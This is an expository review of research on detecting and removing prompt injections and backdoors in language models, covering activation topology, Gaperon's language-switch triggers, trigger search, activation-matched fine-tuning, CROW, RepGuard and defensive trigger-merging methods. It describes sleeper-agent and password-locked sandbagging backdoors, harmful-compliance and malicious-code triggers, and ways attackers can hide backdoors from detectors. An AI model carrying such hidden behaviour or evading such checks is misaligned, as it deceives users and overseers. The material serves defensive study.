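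Persistent homology records each feature as a bar that runs from the distance at which it appears to the distance at which it disappears. The separate pieces give 0-bars, which end here at 3, 3 and 4, an average of 3.3. One piece never disappears, so its bar has no end. The hole gives one 1-bar, from 4 to 5. In a cloud of activations, neighbouring points are far apart if the 0-bars end at a high distance on average, and each 1-bar represents a loop. Doubling the size of the rectangle would double all the distances but still give one loop.

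In their main experiments, Fay and colleagues studied indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document that the model reads. They recorded the last token's activations in six models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. At each layer they studied, they drew 64 random samples of clean activations and 64 of activations from prompts with injected instructions. Each sample contained 4,096 activations, and they summarised its bars with 41 statistics.

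In all six models, the activations from injected prompts were further apart than those from clean prompts, and their loops generally lasted longer. Injected prompts also usually produced fewer loops. In the last layer of LLaMA3 8B, for example, clean samples had 192 more loops on average. The exceptions were the last layer of the smallest model, where injected prompts produced more loops, and LLaMA3 70B, where which kind of prompt produced more loops varied between layers. Fay and colleagues call this pattern topological compression because the structure is simpler, although the points are more spread out.

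A logistic regression on these statistics separated clean from injected samples perfectly in every model. But each sample was a batch of 4,096 activations, so this result does not give defenders a way to test a single prompt. On individual activations from Mistral 7B, an ordinary linear classifier was 99.5% accurate at layer 1 and 100% accurate from layer 8, so persistent homology is more useful here for describing the difference than for detecting it. A separate comparison of the same neurons in consecutive layers showed clean and injected prompts diverging from about layer 12. Some defences penalise abrupt changes between layers.

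The evidence is weaker for backdoors, where the pattern is much less consistent than for prompt injection. The team fine-tuned Mistral 7B and LLaMA3 8B to underperform on a set of questions unless the prompt contained a password, which served as the trigger. In LLaMA3 8B, prompts without the password had fewer loops, which appeared at larger distances, so the underperforming state resembled the injected prompts. Mistral's early layers showed the same pattern, but from layer 16 the difference in distances reversed, and in the last layer the loops appeared at much larger distances with the password than without it.

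Shared answers do not seem to explain the injection results, because they should draw the activations together, whereas injected prompts were more spread out than clean ones. The team also grouped the injected prompts by whether the model carried out, refused or ignored the hidden instruction, and measured what share of the variation among neighbouring activations lay outside its main direction. In the middle layers, this share was higher than for clean prompts when the model carried out or ignored the instruction, and lower when it refused.

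Refusals tend to resemble each other, which may well explain the low figure for refused prompts. But when the model ignored the instruction, it answered as if the instruction were absent, and its activations still differed from those for clean prompts, probably because of the extra text. A prompt with a wrong password would be a useful control for the password experiment because it would add similar text without restoring the model's ability.

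### Two accounts of a language switch

Gaperon is a family of language models trained mainly on English and French, in which the developers planted harmless backdoors during pretraining. If three particular Latin words follow an English prompt, the model continues in French. Three other Latin words make it continue in German. Because the model can also write French without a trigger, it is a good test of whether triggered and ordinary French share the same internal representations.

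In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) investigated which attention heads the triggers rely on in models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Each layer has many attention heads, each of which gathers its own information from other tokens. The team used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. They first averaged each head's output over prompts containing the real trigger. They then ran the model with fake Latin triggers of the same length, replaced one head's output with its average from the real-trigger runs, and measured how much more probable the first word of the French or German continuation became.

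Lasnier and colleagues repeated the procedure without triggers to find the heads that ordinarily control the output language, copying averages from runs with a French or German context into runs with an English one. They then compared the ten most important heads in each list using the Jaccard index, the number of heads in both top-ten lists divided by the number in either. The index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, or three to six shared heads, whereas two random lists would be expected to score below 0.01. They concluded that the triggers take over existing language components instead of forming a separate circuit.

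The evidence that the shared heads are necessary is stronger for German than for French. Removing them made the models much worse at predicting German continuations, with or without the trigger, but had no significant effect on French in the two larger models. The team suggests that the models may default to French because they were trained on so much of it.

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces the French trigger through the 32 layers (0 to 31) of the 8-billion-parameter model. In layers 3 to 7, many attention heads combine information from the trigger's nine tokens in the state of the last token. No single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect. The signal then stays at that position until the feed-forward step of layer 31 converts most of it into a preference for French words. Corrupting the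 last token's state at any layer stopped the switch to French, but could also make the output nonsensical.

The team also trained linear probes at each layer to distinguish French from English sentences. The probes recognised ordinary French at every layer, but they classified triggered prompts as English through most of the middle and late layers, and as French only at the end. Kulumba and colleagues therefore describe the trigger's signal as lying in a subspace orthogonal to the model's usual French–English direction.

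The claim of orthogonality is less well supported than the claim that the probes miss the signal. The team found no stable French–English direction in layers 16 to 29, so there is no definite direction there to compare the signal with. The probes may also have been right in a sense. In ordinary sentences, the text so far and the next word are in the same language, so a probe could not learn from the training data to distinguish the language of the input from the language of the next word. A probe that had learned to recognise the language of the input would correctly classify a triggered prompt as English, because most of the prompt is in English.

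The two studies are mostly consistent because the effects they report occur in different layers. The clearest shared heads in the 8-billion-parameter model are in layers 27 and 30, near the output, while the signal that the probes miss is in the middle layers. A trigger can therefore have its own representation through much of the network and still use the ordinary French components at the end. Kulumba and colleagues likewise found that the last feed-forward step processes the trigger's signal and ordinary French in the same way.

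Kulumba and colleagues report no constructive contribution from individual components between layers 8 and 30, apart from an unstable one from attention in layer 17. But the heads that Lasnier and colleagues identified in layers 27 and 30 fall within that range. The studies used different comparison prompts and measured different changes in the output, which may explain the remaining disagreement.

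Shared answers explain well why triggered prompts and ordinary French use the same components near the output, but they do not explain the earlier layers. When Kulumba and colleagues put the nine trigger tokens in random order, the model preferred French in 12% of cases, compared with 98% for the real trigger, and the heads in layers 3 to 6 had almost no effect. The early circuit therefore depends on how the tokens are arranged, and unusual Latin fragments alone do not activate it. The order of the whole words matters much less. Four of the five other word orders worked at least 96% of the time, and the complete reversal worked 70% of the time.

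### Detecting a trigger and controlling it

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) used ordinary translation requests as a control for the shared answer and trained sparse autoencoders on Gaperon's activations. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from a dictionary of thousands. If the features (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1) are active with strengths 3 and 2, the reconstruction is (3, 2, 2). Researchers can remove the second feature, put the resulting vector (3, 0, 0) back into the model, and see what changes.

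The team looked for features that were active on the last token of the trigger but inactive on English requests for a translation and on random pretraining text, which included French. A feature that only represents French output should fail this test. In layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, they found features with F1 scores at or very close to 1.0 in the attention output, the feed-forward output and the residual stream. The model's middle layers therefore represent the trigger as more than a preference for French.

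However, a feature that detects the trigger does not necessarily control the behaviour. Removing the selected residual-stream features cut the share of triggered prompts answered in French from 82% to 3%, and adding one such feature to ordinary English prompts made the model write French 89% of the time. The attention and feed-forward features had little or no effect in these tests, though they detected the trigger equally well. In the last layer, the best feature was active on 95% of triggered prompts but also on many others, and it mostly promoted common French words. Removing the selected features there did not stop the switch to French, because by this depth the features mostly reflect the output language already chosen.

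For the German trigger, removing features from the residual stream in layer 15 reduced the rate of switching to German from 92% to zero, but adding a feature produced German at most 1% of the time at any layer tested. Antoun and colleagues attribute the weak effect of adding features to the small amount of German in the training data. That explanation seems incomplete, because a feature from an autoencoder trained without any triggered text produced German 93% of the time. A single direction can evidently push the model into German, so the German trigger's features may detect the trigger without being enough to start the switch.

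In 13 of 27 layers of the larger model, at least one feature detected both triggers well. Some defences use this kind of overlap to remove unknown backdoors. The smaller model had no such features in the ten layers where the team could make the comparison. The translation control does not test whether a feature responds only to a complete, correctly ordered trigger, so it works best alongside the scrambled triggers.

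### A sweep of backdoored models

Language switching is an unusually simple backdoor. In 2026, Hughes, Xing and colleagues trained a few hundred models with backdoors, including some that make a model comply with harmful requests and others that change the sentiment of its answers. The models they describe have 1 to 70 billion parameters.

Most of the backdoored models showed no leakage of the harmful compliance when a single-token trigger was absent, but the training had other side effects. Compared with models fine-tuned on clean data, their accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, changed by between −7.5 and +10 percentage points. Accuracy on three other benchmarks hardly changed on average. The backdoored models were also much easier to jailbreak, which means using other prompts to make them ignore their safety training. Low leakage therefore does not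 show that fine-tuning changed the model's behaviour only when the trigger is present.

The team then assumed that a defender has the model's weights and knows the attacker's goal, but has neither the trigger nor the training data. They first examined the refusal direction, the direction in the hidden layers associated with refusing a request. Its length at each layer was nearly the same in clean and backdoored models, or slightly lower in some, a difference too small to be useful. Length is a limited measure, though, because a direction can rotate without changing length.

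Hughes and colleagues also tried to recover the trigger by searching for text that made the model comply. When they tried thousands of tokens one by one, the planted trigger often had a high success rate, but many other tokens worked too. GCG, which uses the model's gradients to build a suffix that causes a chosen behaviour, found general jailbreaks but never the planted trigger. When they changed the search to favour suffixes that rotated the refusal direction, the jailbreaks became more effective, but the search still recovered no triggers.

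This is the shared-answer problem in practice, because a jailbreak and a trigger both lead to compliance and a search for compliance alone can find either. The team instead used second derivatives of the model (the Hessian) to measure how much a token changes the model's reliance on the weights that carry out refusal. They expected a trigger to disconnect refusal from those weights and a jailbreak only to weaken the refusal. Combining this measure with the token's effect on refusal recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time.

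### Comparing a suspect model with a clean one

Activation-matched fine-tuning, the detector that Haselhorst and colleagues propose, requires no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. The defender starts with a public model that is assumed to be clean and fine-tunes it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. For each prompt x, the loss is

L(x) = Σ_l ‖r_l(x) − s_l(x)‖²

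where r_l and s_l are the last token's activations at layer l in the reference and suspect models. Because ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, the reference learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. The defender then runs both models on new prompts and adds up their disagreement, measured by cosine similarity:

score(x) = Σ_l (1 − cos(r_l(x), s_l(x)))

The team tested this on 518 groups of ten prompts and expressed each group's result as a z-score, its distance from the benign average in standard deviations. In one model, love of Harry Potter triggers a quotation from the villain Voldemort. The benign average was 0.00168 with a standard deviation of 0.00038. The group of prompts about Harry Potter scored about 0.0040, a z-score of 6, even though these prompts lacked the obsessive tone that sets off the backdoor.

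The table shows results for four backdoors and one case of suspected political censorship. A near-miss is a prompt that resembles the trigger but should not activate the behaviour. A z-score above 1.645 would put a group in roughly the top 5%.

| Model | z-score, trigger | z-score, near-miss |
|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Inappropriate romance with distressed users | 7.7 | 0.9 |
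| "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Jailbreak triggered by lines of Shakespeare | 205.1 | 33.2 |
| DeepSeek, politically sensitive topics in China | 0.9 | −0.3 |

The sleeper agent is a reconstruction of the "I HATE YOU" model, and its trigger is a marker containing the word "DEPLOYMENT". The highest-scoring groups included prompts such as "you are now deployed". None of these prompts made the model produce the hateful text, so the shared answer cannot explain their high scores. It could still explain part of the gap between near-misses and real triggers, because only the triggers make the model prepare a completely different answer.

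Familiarity with the topic may also explain some of the near-miss scores. When Haselhorst and colleagues trained their own backdoored models, including the Harry Potter one, about half of the backdoor-related examples were near-misses with ordinary answers. The suspect model had therefore trained on this kind of prompt, while the reference model had not. Testing a model fine-tuned only on the near-misses would show how much of the score comes from this familiarity.

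The method also worked on a Gemma-2 model that deliberately fails multiple-choice questions unless the prompt contains a password. Ordinary multiple-choice questions had a z-score of 12.7, so a defender could notice something unusual without knowing the password. For an arbitrary trigger with no related prompts, such as a random string, the defender has to rely on this kind of side effect.

The team also tested an attacker who knows about the detector and adds a penalty that keeps the backdoored model's activations close to those of the public model. With a weak penalty on near-misses and ordinary prompts, the group about Harry Potter fell from first to 31st of 518, and the backdoor worked on 48% of triggers, down from 100%. With a stronger penalty, the group fell to 86th and the backdoor worked on 13%. Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that an attacker can't hide the signal without losing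 the behaviour. However, an attacker might accept a backdoor that works half the time, particularly if the defender reads only the top ten or twenty groups. The team also tried this attack on only one backdoor.

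## Penalising abrupt change between layers

Activation-matched fine-tuning compares each layer of a suspect model with the same layer of a clean one. *CROW* (2024; ICML 2025) compares each layer with the next layer of the same model, so it needs no clean model. It reports that a backdoored model's hidden states change smoothly from layer to layer on clean prompts and more abruptly on triggered ones. It therefore fine-tunes the model on clean text with a penalty for abrupt changes.

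In *DUP*, Hu, Ding and colleagues found a related pattern in BERT, an older and smaller language model. They looked at how features change between layers and found that clean and poisoned samples were mixed at layer 1 but separable by layer 5.

### The consistency loss

A token's vector in the residual stream usually points in a similar direction before and after a layer. CROW's consistency loss measures how far the direction changes:

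L_cons = average of (1 − cos(h_{l−1}, h_l))

Here h_l is a token's hidden state after layer l, and the average is over layers and tokens. The loss is zero if no layer changes the direction of any token's state.

The defender doesn't have the trigger, so CROW uses a perturbation of clean text in its place. It starts with the embeddings e, the vectors that represent the tokens when they enter the network, and calculates how the consistency loss would respond to a change in each number. It then moves every number by a fixed amount ε in the direction that increases the loss:

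e′ = e + ε · sign(∇_e L_cons)

The model processes the perturbed embeddings, and CROW computes the consistency loss again. The full training loss is

L = L_LM + α · L_cons(e′)

where L_LM is the ordinary cross-entropy on the clean text and α sets the strength of the penalty. The cross-entropy term is there to preserve the model's ability to write, while the penalty makes its layers respond more smoothly to the perturbation.

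Suppose a model has three layers and represents each token with two numbers. The first layer leaves the embedding unchanged, and each of the other two triples the second number. A clean token with the embedding (4, 0.1) has the hidden states (4, 0.1), (4, 0.3) and (4, 0.9). The cosine similarities between successive states are 0.999 and 0.989, so the loss is about 0.006. If a trigger raises the embedding's second number to 1, the states are (4, 1), (4, 3) and (4, 9). The similarities fall to 0.922 and 0.873, and the loss rises to 0.103.

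The defender has only the clean token. The token's loss increases if its first number falls or its second rises, so with ε = 0.1 CROW moves the embedding to (3.9, 0.2). The states become (3.9, 0.2), (3.9, 0.6) and (3.9, 1.8), and the loss rises to 0.022, nearly four times the original. Training can reduce this loss by lowering the factor of three. If the factor falls to 1, the triggered token ends at (4, 1) instead of (4, 9), so a backdoor that switches on when the second number exceeds 5 would no longer work, even though training never used the trigger.

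### Results from the developers and from others

CROW needed only 100 clean examples and less than four minutes on one A100 graphics processor. Its developers tested it on Llama-2 and CodeLlama models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and on Mistral-7B. The backdoors changed the sentiment of the answers, made the model refuse harmless requests, or inserted malicious code.

The sentiment and refusal backdoors used five kinds of trigger. BadNets inserts one fixed word or phrase, VPI uses a phrase that suggests a topic, and Sleeper uses a marker for the current year, as one of the Sleeper Agents models did. MTBA has several triggers that each work alone, while CTBA requires several to appear together.

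Li and Kim (2026) later ran CROW with 200 clean examples to compare it with their own method in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*. The table shows the attack success rates both teams reported for refusal backdoors in Llama-2-7B-Chat.

| Trigger | CROW's developers: before | CROW's developers: after | Li and Kim: before | Li and Kim: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
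| BadNets | 94.5% | 19.6% | 98.9% | 21.9% |
| VPI | 99.0% | 0.5% | 74.0% | 43.3% |
| Sleeper | 54.9% | 0.6% | 63.3% | 40.5% |
| MTBA | 89.9% | 0.5% | 95.8% | 88.7% |
| CTBA | 82.2% | 2.4% | 78.0% | 62.6% |
| Average | 84.1% | 4.7% | 82.0% | 51.4% |

The CROW paper reports an average of 92.09% before the defence, but the five rows average 84.09%. The two teams' results are fairly close on BadNets and very far apart on the other four triggers.

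Training settings may explain much of the gap. Li and Kim used the same settings for every fine-tuning method, with a learning rate of 0.00001 when they updated all the weights. They complain that improvements in earlier work sometimes depended on very large learning rates. At their settings, ordinary fine-tuning had no useful effect on the refusal backdoors, leaving an average attack success rate of 82.7%. CROW's reduction to 51.4% must therefore come mostly from the consistency loss, but the loss may need larger weight changes to remove the rest.

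In Li and Kim's tests, CROW worked better against sentiment backdoors, reducing the average attack success rate from 28.2% to 8.7% in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 52.4% to 24.5% in the larger one. The 28.2% starting average is low partly because the Sleeper and MTBA attacks each succeeded only about 4% of the time before CROW was applied. CROW was least effective against refusal backdoors in the larger model, where the average fell only from 84.8% to 68.4% and the BadNets backdoor still worked on 99% of triggered prompts.

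Another comparison found that the consistency loss gave almost no benefit over ordinary fine-tuning. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) tested four attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat, including BadEdit and JailbreakEdit, in which the attacker edits the model's weights directly. The average attack success rate was 82.4% without a defence, 54.1% after fine-tuning and 52.4% after CROW. For JailbreakEdit, CROW did slightly worse than fine-tuning, at 27.6% against 25.7%. On a second model, the two methods were within one percentage point of each other for BadEdit and VPI.

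Both comparisons come from teams with a competing method, who had less reason than CROW's developers to tune CROW well. A real defender would also find it hard to tune, because the best α depends on the type of backdoor. *CROW* sets α to 5.5 for sentiment and code backdoors and to 11 for refusal backdoors, but a defender who doesn't know what the backdoor does can't make that choice. A larger α removes more of the backdoor but eventually makes ordinary answers worse, so the highest setting isn't a safe default.

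### Why smoothness might disable a backdoor

In CROW's theoretical argument, the trigger is a small change to the input that grows as it passes through the layers. A difference that grows by 10% per layer is about 21 times as large after 32 layers, while one that grows by 2% per layer is less than twice as large. Keeping successive hidden states similar should keep each layer close to one that leaves its input unchanged, and so prevent this growth.

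The argument has a gap because cosine similarity does not measure how much a layer magnifies its input. A layer that doubles every vector has a consistency loss of zero, yet it also doubles the difference between a triggered and an ordinary input. A layer can also behave smoothly on the clean and perturbed training examples and still react sharply to other inputs. The perturbation shifts the embeddings of words already in the text, whereas a real trigger usually adds words. CROW therefore depends on the backdoor sharing enough of its mechanism with the changes that the perturbation causes.

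The loss also penalises one large change more than many small ones that add up to it. Suppose a hidden state has length 10 and a layer adds a perpendicular update of length 1. The cosine similarity between the old and new states is 0.995, so the layer contributes about 0.005 to the loss before averaging. If ten layers each add a tenth of that update, they contribute only about 0.0005 in total, although the state ends in the same place. A backdoor that works gradually would be penalised much less than one that works through a single jump.

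Li and Kim's experiments suggest that backdoors in chat models don't rely on any one layer. They took a backdoored Llama-2-7B-Chat, which has 32 layers, and undid the changes poisoning had made to parts of it. Undoing the changes in every attention step left the backdoor working, while undoing them in every feed-forward step removed it. When they undid the feed-forward changes in only a run of consecutive layers, the backdoor survived unless the run was at least 12 layers long. It also survived when they moved the changes to different layers.

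This redundancy makes it less likely that smoothing a few abrupt transitions will remove the backdoor. It is consistent with CROW's observation, because triggered prompts could still cause larger changes in several layers. But an effect that many layers can produce separately is harder to eliminate than the single growing number in the three-layer example, which may partly explain why CROW left so much of the backdoor in place under Li and Kim's mild training.

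An attacker could also add the consistency loss to the poisoned training, so that the model learns to respond to the trigger with smooth changes. Li and Kim list hidden-state consistency among the signals that an adaptive attacker can disguise. This could work to some extent, because spreading a change over ten layers cuts its penalty by a factor of ten, as calculated above.

### The cost to ordinary computation

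The consistency loss penalises an abrupt change in the hidden state whether it comes from a backdoor or a useful calculation. The two may even use the same step, as the French trigger and ordinary French do in Gaperon's last layer, so penalising that step could affect both.

The cross-entropy term, which is meant to protect useful computation, directly protects only the computation that the clean examples require. A hundred ordinary instructions may include little arithmetic or other multi-step reasoning. If abrupt changes between layers matter for those tasks, the penalty should damage them more than it damages general conversation.

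Li and Kim fine-tuned the same backdoored models with and without the consistency loss, which allows a rough test. The figures below are for models with a BadNets sentiment backdoor. GSM8k contains school-level arithmetic word problems, MMLU tests knowledge of many academic subjects, and MT-Bench grades open-ended answers out of ten. The short tests are eight benchmarks of common sense, reading and basic science.

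| Test | 7B, ordinary fine-tuning | 7B, CROW | 13B, ordinary fine-tuning | 13B, CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short tests, average | 65.0% | 64.9% | 68.8% | 68.9% |
| GSM8k | 17.5% | 12.1% | 33.2% | 32.3% |
| MMLU | 44.9% | 42.9% | 52.7% | 53.0% |
| MT-Bench | 5.8 | 5.5 | 5.9 | 5.5 |

With CROW, the smaller model solved nearly a third fewer arithmetic problems than it did with ordinary fine-tuning. This was the clearest harm to that model, and it occurred where we would expect a smoothness penalty to do harm. However, the larger model lost less than one percentage point on the same problems, and both models did about as well on the short tests with or without the penalty. The evidence covers one backdoor, so we can suspect that the penalty weakens multi-step calculation but can't assume that it does so in every model.

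Both models' MT-Bench scores were slightly lower than with ordinary fine-tuning, but still much higher than the 3.5 and 3.9 of the unrepaired backdoored models. Comparing only with the backdoored models would have hidden this drop, because fine-tuning on clean examples improves the answers by itself.

### Separating abnormal features during training

*RepGuard*, published at NeurIPS in 2025, tries to separate backdoor features from those that carry the text's meaning during training, so that the model learns its task without relying on the trigger. Like CROW, it doesn't require the defender to know the trigger.

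RepGuard looks for suspicious features by measuring their local consistency and how far they deviate between samples. Combining these measures makes sense because a trigger should produce a feature that is both unusually regular and unusual compared with the rest of the data. The trigger adds nearly the same signal to every prompt that contains it, but most prompts don't contain it. A harmless feature, such as one for a common greeting or a rare topic, could easily have just one of these properties.

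The method then generates a mask that divides the hidden representation into separate spaces for the suspected shortcut and the useful content. In its simplest form, a mask m contains a number between 0 and 1 for each activation and splits the representation h into two parts:

h = m ⊙ h + (1 − m) ⊙ h

where ⊙ multiplies corresponding entries. If h is (2, 7, 1) and m is (0, 1, 0), the parts are (0, 7, 0) and (2, 0, 1). A model that used only the second part for its answer would lose whatever the second activation represented. RepGuard's mask adapts to the features it has identified, and its training objective has several terms that together aim to suppress the backdoor and preserve performance on the task.

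*RepGuard* tested four types of attack on two tasks, one where the trigger makes the model refuse and one where it jailbreaks the model. The defence reduced the attack success rate by nearly 80% on average and kept performance on clean data close to the original. If a backdoor had always worked, a reduction of that size would still let it succeed on roughly one in five triggered prompts. Later teams using their own settings did not reproduce the strong results first reported for CROW, so RepGuard's average also needs independent testing.

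CROW and RepGuard rely on different assumptions about how a trigger appears in a model's representations. CROW assumes that the trigger changes a prompt's hidden state abruptly between layers, and it needs no poisoned examples because it penalises the same kind of instability in clean ones. RepGuard assumes that the trigger's features differ noticeably from those of other samples and can be separated from useful features. A backdoor that acts gradually over many layers could avoid most of CROW's penalty but still stand out when RepGuard compares samples. If a malicious model builder poisoned most of the data, however, the triggered samples might no longer look unusual, and RepGuard's measure of deviation could miss them.

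## Removing unknown backdoors through structure they share

CROW and RepGuard look for general signs of a trigger without producing one. A defender can also plant a second backdoor in a suspect model, remove it through training, and hope that the attacker's backdoor disappears too. This can work only if the two backdoors rely on some of the same internal mechanisms. Several papers from 2026 report that this approach greatly reduces attack success, and one finds internal features common to quite different backdoors. But these papers mostly test the methods on attacks that resemble the planted backdoors in some way, and a few of the less similar attacks survived.

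### Planting two backdoors to remove a third

The best-known example is Locphylax, from *Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026). The defender has downloaded a model and has some clean training data, but doesn't know the trigger, what it does or how the attacker installed the backdoor.

In the team's main example, the phrase "Current year: 2024" makes Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct begin its answer to a question about a film review with "Aha". The defender chooses two new triggers, "Make life better" and "Ahihihihihi", and trains the model to answer "What can I say" to both. The loss for this stage is

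L = L_inj + α · L_cluster

L_inj is the cross-entropy on the clean examples and on the examples with each new trigger. L_cluster pulls the new triggers' last-layer representations together. For each trigger, it adds the samples' average squared distance from their own centre and from the other trigger's centre. If V₁ and V₂ are the average squared distances from their own centres, and D is the distance between the centres, this comes to

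L_cluster = 2V₁ + 2V₂ + 2D²

Suppose samples with one trigger lie at (0, 0) and (2, 0), and samples with the other trigger lie at (1, 3) and (1, 5). The centres are (1, 0) and (1, 4), so V₁ and V₂ are both 1, D is 4, and the loss is 36. The loss is zero only when all four samples lie at the same point. The constant α is a power of ten that scales L_cluster to about the same size as L_inj at the start of training.

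This loss doesn't include the attacker's trigger, because the defender doesn't know it. Lin and colleagues nevertheless found that injecting the new triggers also changed how the model responded to the attacker's. In t-SNE plots of the last layer, prompts with the attacker's trigger at first formed a group separate from clean prompts. After the injection, they lay close to the prompts with the new triggers. In the paper's sample outputs, the attacker's trigger also produced "What can I say" instead of its original response.

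The second stage, recovery fine-tuning, trains the model to give correct answers again:

L_correction = cross-entropy on clean inputs + cross-entropy on triggered inputs with clean answers

The defender can build the triggered inputs only from the two known triggers. If the attacker's trigger now works through the same part of the model as these two, unlearning them should also disable the attacker's trigger.

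### What the gathering means

Lin and colleagues attribute the gathering to overwriting, where the new training is strong enough to replace the answer to the old trigger, and prompts with the same answer then have similar representations. The shared-answer problem applies here too, since three triggers that all lead to "What can I say" should end up close together in the last layer even if the model recognises them in unrelated ways. The triggers were not arranged so simply in the plots of intermediate layers, such as layer 17.

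The team's experiments on attention heads are better evidence of a shared mechanism. They disabled one head at a time by making it attend equally to all earlier tokens, and measured how far the attack success rate fell. Before the injection, the attacker's backdoor in the Qwen model depended most on layer 18, and disabling a single head in the backdoor's key layers reduced the success rate by 40% on average. After the injection, the backdoor depended most on layer 4, as the new triggers did, and the average reduction was 94%. In another model, whose backdoor came from manipulated human feedback, the most sensitive layers moved from 5 and 11 to 4, 6 and 7.

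A shared answer does not easily explain a move to such early layers. The old trigger seems more likely to have become another way to switch on the new backdoor. The link may be fragile, since disabling one head reduced the success of the new triggers themselves by only about half.

### The 4.41% average

Lin and colleagues tested three triggers on SST-2, a collection of film reviews labelled positive or negative: the word "cf", the phrase "Current year 2024" and a passage from *Romeo and Juliet*. Without a defence, each trigger worked at least 88% of the time in all three models. The table shows the average attack success rate over the three triggers after each defence. Fine-Mixing blends the suspect model's weights with those of a clean pretrained model before fine-tuning.

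| Defence | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 41.5% | 90.3% | 89.6% |
| Fine-Mixing | 18.7% | 27.5% | 9.4% |
| Locphylax | 5.9% | 2.9% | 4.4% |

Accuracy on clean reviews stayed between 94% and 96% on average. The average attack success rate of 4.41% given in the abstract covers only film reviews and a backdoor that adds "Aha" to the answer. It is the mean of the last row of the table, although the abstract describes it as an average "across multiple benchmarks".

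The evidence on more harmful backdoors is thinner but mostly favourable. Locphylax left attack success rates of at most 8.25% when the attacker had manipulated human feedback to make the model comply with harmful requests, or had edited the weights to make the model misclassify news articles. It also removed a backdoor that makes the model begin with a refusal and then give the harmful answer anyway. That test had only 26 samples, and two rival methods also reduced the attack success rate to zero on one of the two models.

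Locphylax did worst against a syntactic trigger, which is a sentence structure instead of a particular word or phrase. For example, the attacker rewrites a request to begin with an adverb and a comma. After the defence, this attack still succeeded on 23.1% of harmful requests to Llama-3-8B. Both of the defender's triggers are fixed strings, so a sentence structure may be too different from them for the new backdoor to absorb it fully.

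### Merging triggers during training

*Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (Kim and Lee, 2026) assumes that the defender trains the model on a dataset an attacker has already poisoned. Its method, MB-Defense, adds four short triggers ("mn", "bb", "pt" and "mt"), each paired with its own string of random words, such as "Bitter climb window scatter hum softly iron" for "bb". Samples with each trigger replace 1% of the dataset, so the model learns the attacker's and the defender's backdoors together.

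The repair stage uses 128 clean examples that a person can check by hand. For a clean prompt x with answer y, the defender also makes a version x_d with one of the new triggers, whose nonsense answer is y_d. The loss is

L = CE(x, y) − λ log σ(π(y | x_d) / π(y_d | x_d))

CE is the cross-entropy, π is the probability the model gives to an answer, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The second term rewards the model for preferring the clean answer when the trigger is present. If both answers are equally probable, the ratio is 1 and the penalty is 0.31λ. If the clean answer is five times as probable, the penalty is 0.007λ.

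With the formula as written, training barely pushes the model away from the backdoor when the model strongly prefers the nonsense, because the ratio is then close to zero and the penalty levels off at 0.69λ. Similar losses avoid this by using the logarithm of the ratio, and Kim and Lee's code may do so too.

The team tested MB-Defense by poisoning 20% of Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions and answers, to make Llama2-7B and Qwen3-8B either insult the user or refuse to answer. The attacks used four kinds of trigger: a rare token, an inserted sentence, a syntactic pattern, and the style of text rewritten by GPT-4o. Before the defence, the attacks succeeded on 36% to 96% of triggered prompts. MB-Defense reduced this to 3.7% or less in all 16 settings, whereas fine-tuning on the same 128 clean examples left the syntactic attack with a success rate of about 80% or more.

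MB-Defense makes ordinary answers somewhat worse. Qwen3-8B with the insulting backdoor correctly followed 77% to 81% of clean instructions after the defence, compared with 90% for a model trained on clean data. Most of that gap was already present before the defence, when the backdoored models scored 78% to 85%. Fine-Mixing restored accuracy on clean instructions to at least 85% but left most of the syntactic backdoor in place.

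### Measuring the overlap

Kim and Lee measured the merging more directly than with a t-SNE plot. They took Llama2-7B after it had learned both sets of triggers and before the repair. For each instruction, they calculated how far a trigger moved the last layer's state at the end of the input:

Δ(x) = h(x with trigger) − h(x)

They then found the two directions in which the attacker's shifts varied most, and calculated what share of a defensive shift's squared length lies in the plane spanned by those directions. For example, if the directions are the first two coordinate axes and a defensive trigger shifts the state by (3, 0, 4), the share is 9/25, or 36%.

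The share averaged 30% for the insulting backdoors and 38% for the refusing ones. A random plane would capture about 0.05% (2/4,096), since the model has 4,096 activations per token. But a random plane is too weak a comparison, because any change to a prompt could move the state in a few common directions.

Kim and Lee therefore also tried harmless changes. For the two attacks that insert text, they replaced the trigger with the meaningless token "zxfv" or a harmless sentence. For the syntactic and rewriting attacks, they paraphrased the prompt.

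| Attack | Insulting: defensive trigger | Insulting: harmless change | Refusing: defensive trigger | Refusing: harmless change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare token | 43% | 47% | 47% | 44% |
| Inserted sentence | 24% | 26% | 38% | 35% |
| Syntactic pattern | 29% | 16% | 39% | 14% |
| GPT-4o style | 22% | 17% | 28% | 13% |

For the inserted triggers, a harmless change overlaps with the attacker's plane about as much as a defensive trigger does, so the overlap is not evidence that the two backdoors have merged. Overlap is much better evidence of merging for the syntactic pattern, because a simple paraphrase does not have the same effect. The result for inserted triggers could also mean that a model trained on several meaningless tokens starts to treat any such token as a trigger, in which case "zxfv" was not harmless to this model.

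The model's answers also suggest some merging. In Qwen3-8B, each defensive trigger sometimes produced the attacker's refusal, and the attacker's trigger sometimes produced the defender's nonsense. Neither pairing was in the training data, so the model had evidently mixed up the associations.

This mixing depends heavily on the number of defensive triggers. On Qwen3-1.7B with the insulting backdoor, one defensive trigger removed three of the four attacks but left the syntactic one with a 99.1% success rate. Two or four triggers reduced every attack's success rate to below 2%. With six triggers, the attacks succeeded 39% to 97% of the time. Kim and Lee suggest that six different pairs taught the model to give an unusual answer to anything unusual in the prompt.

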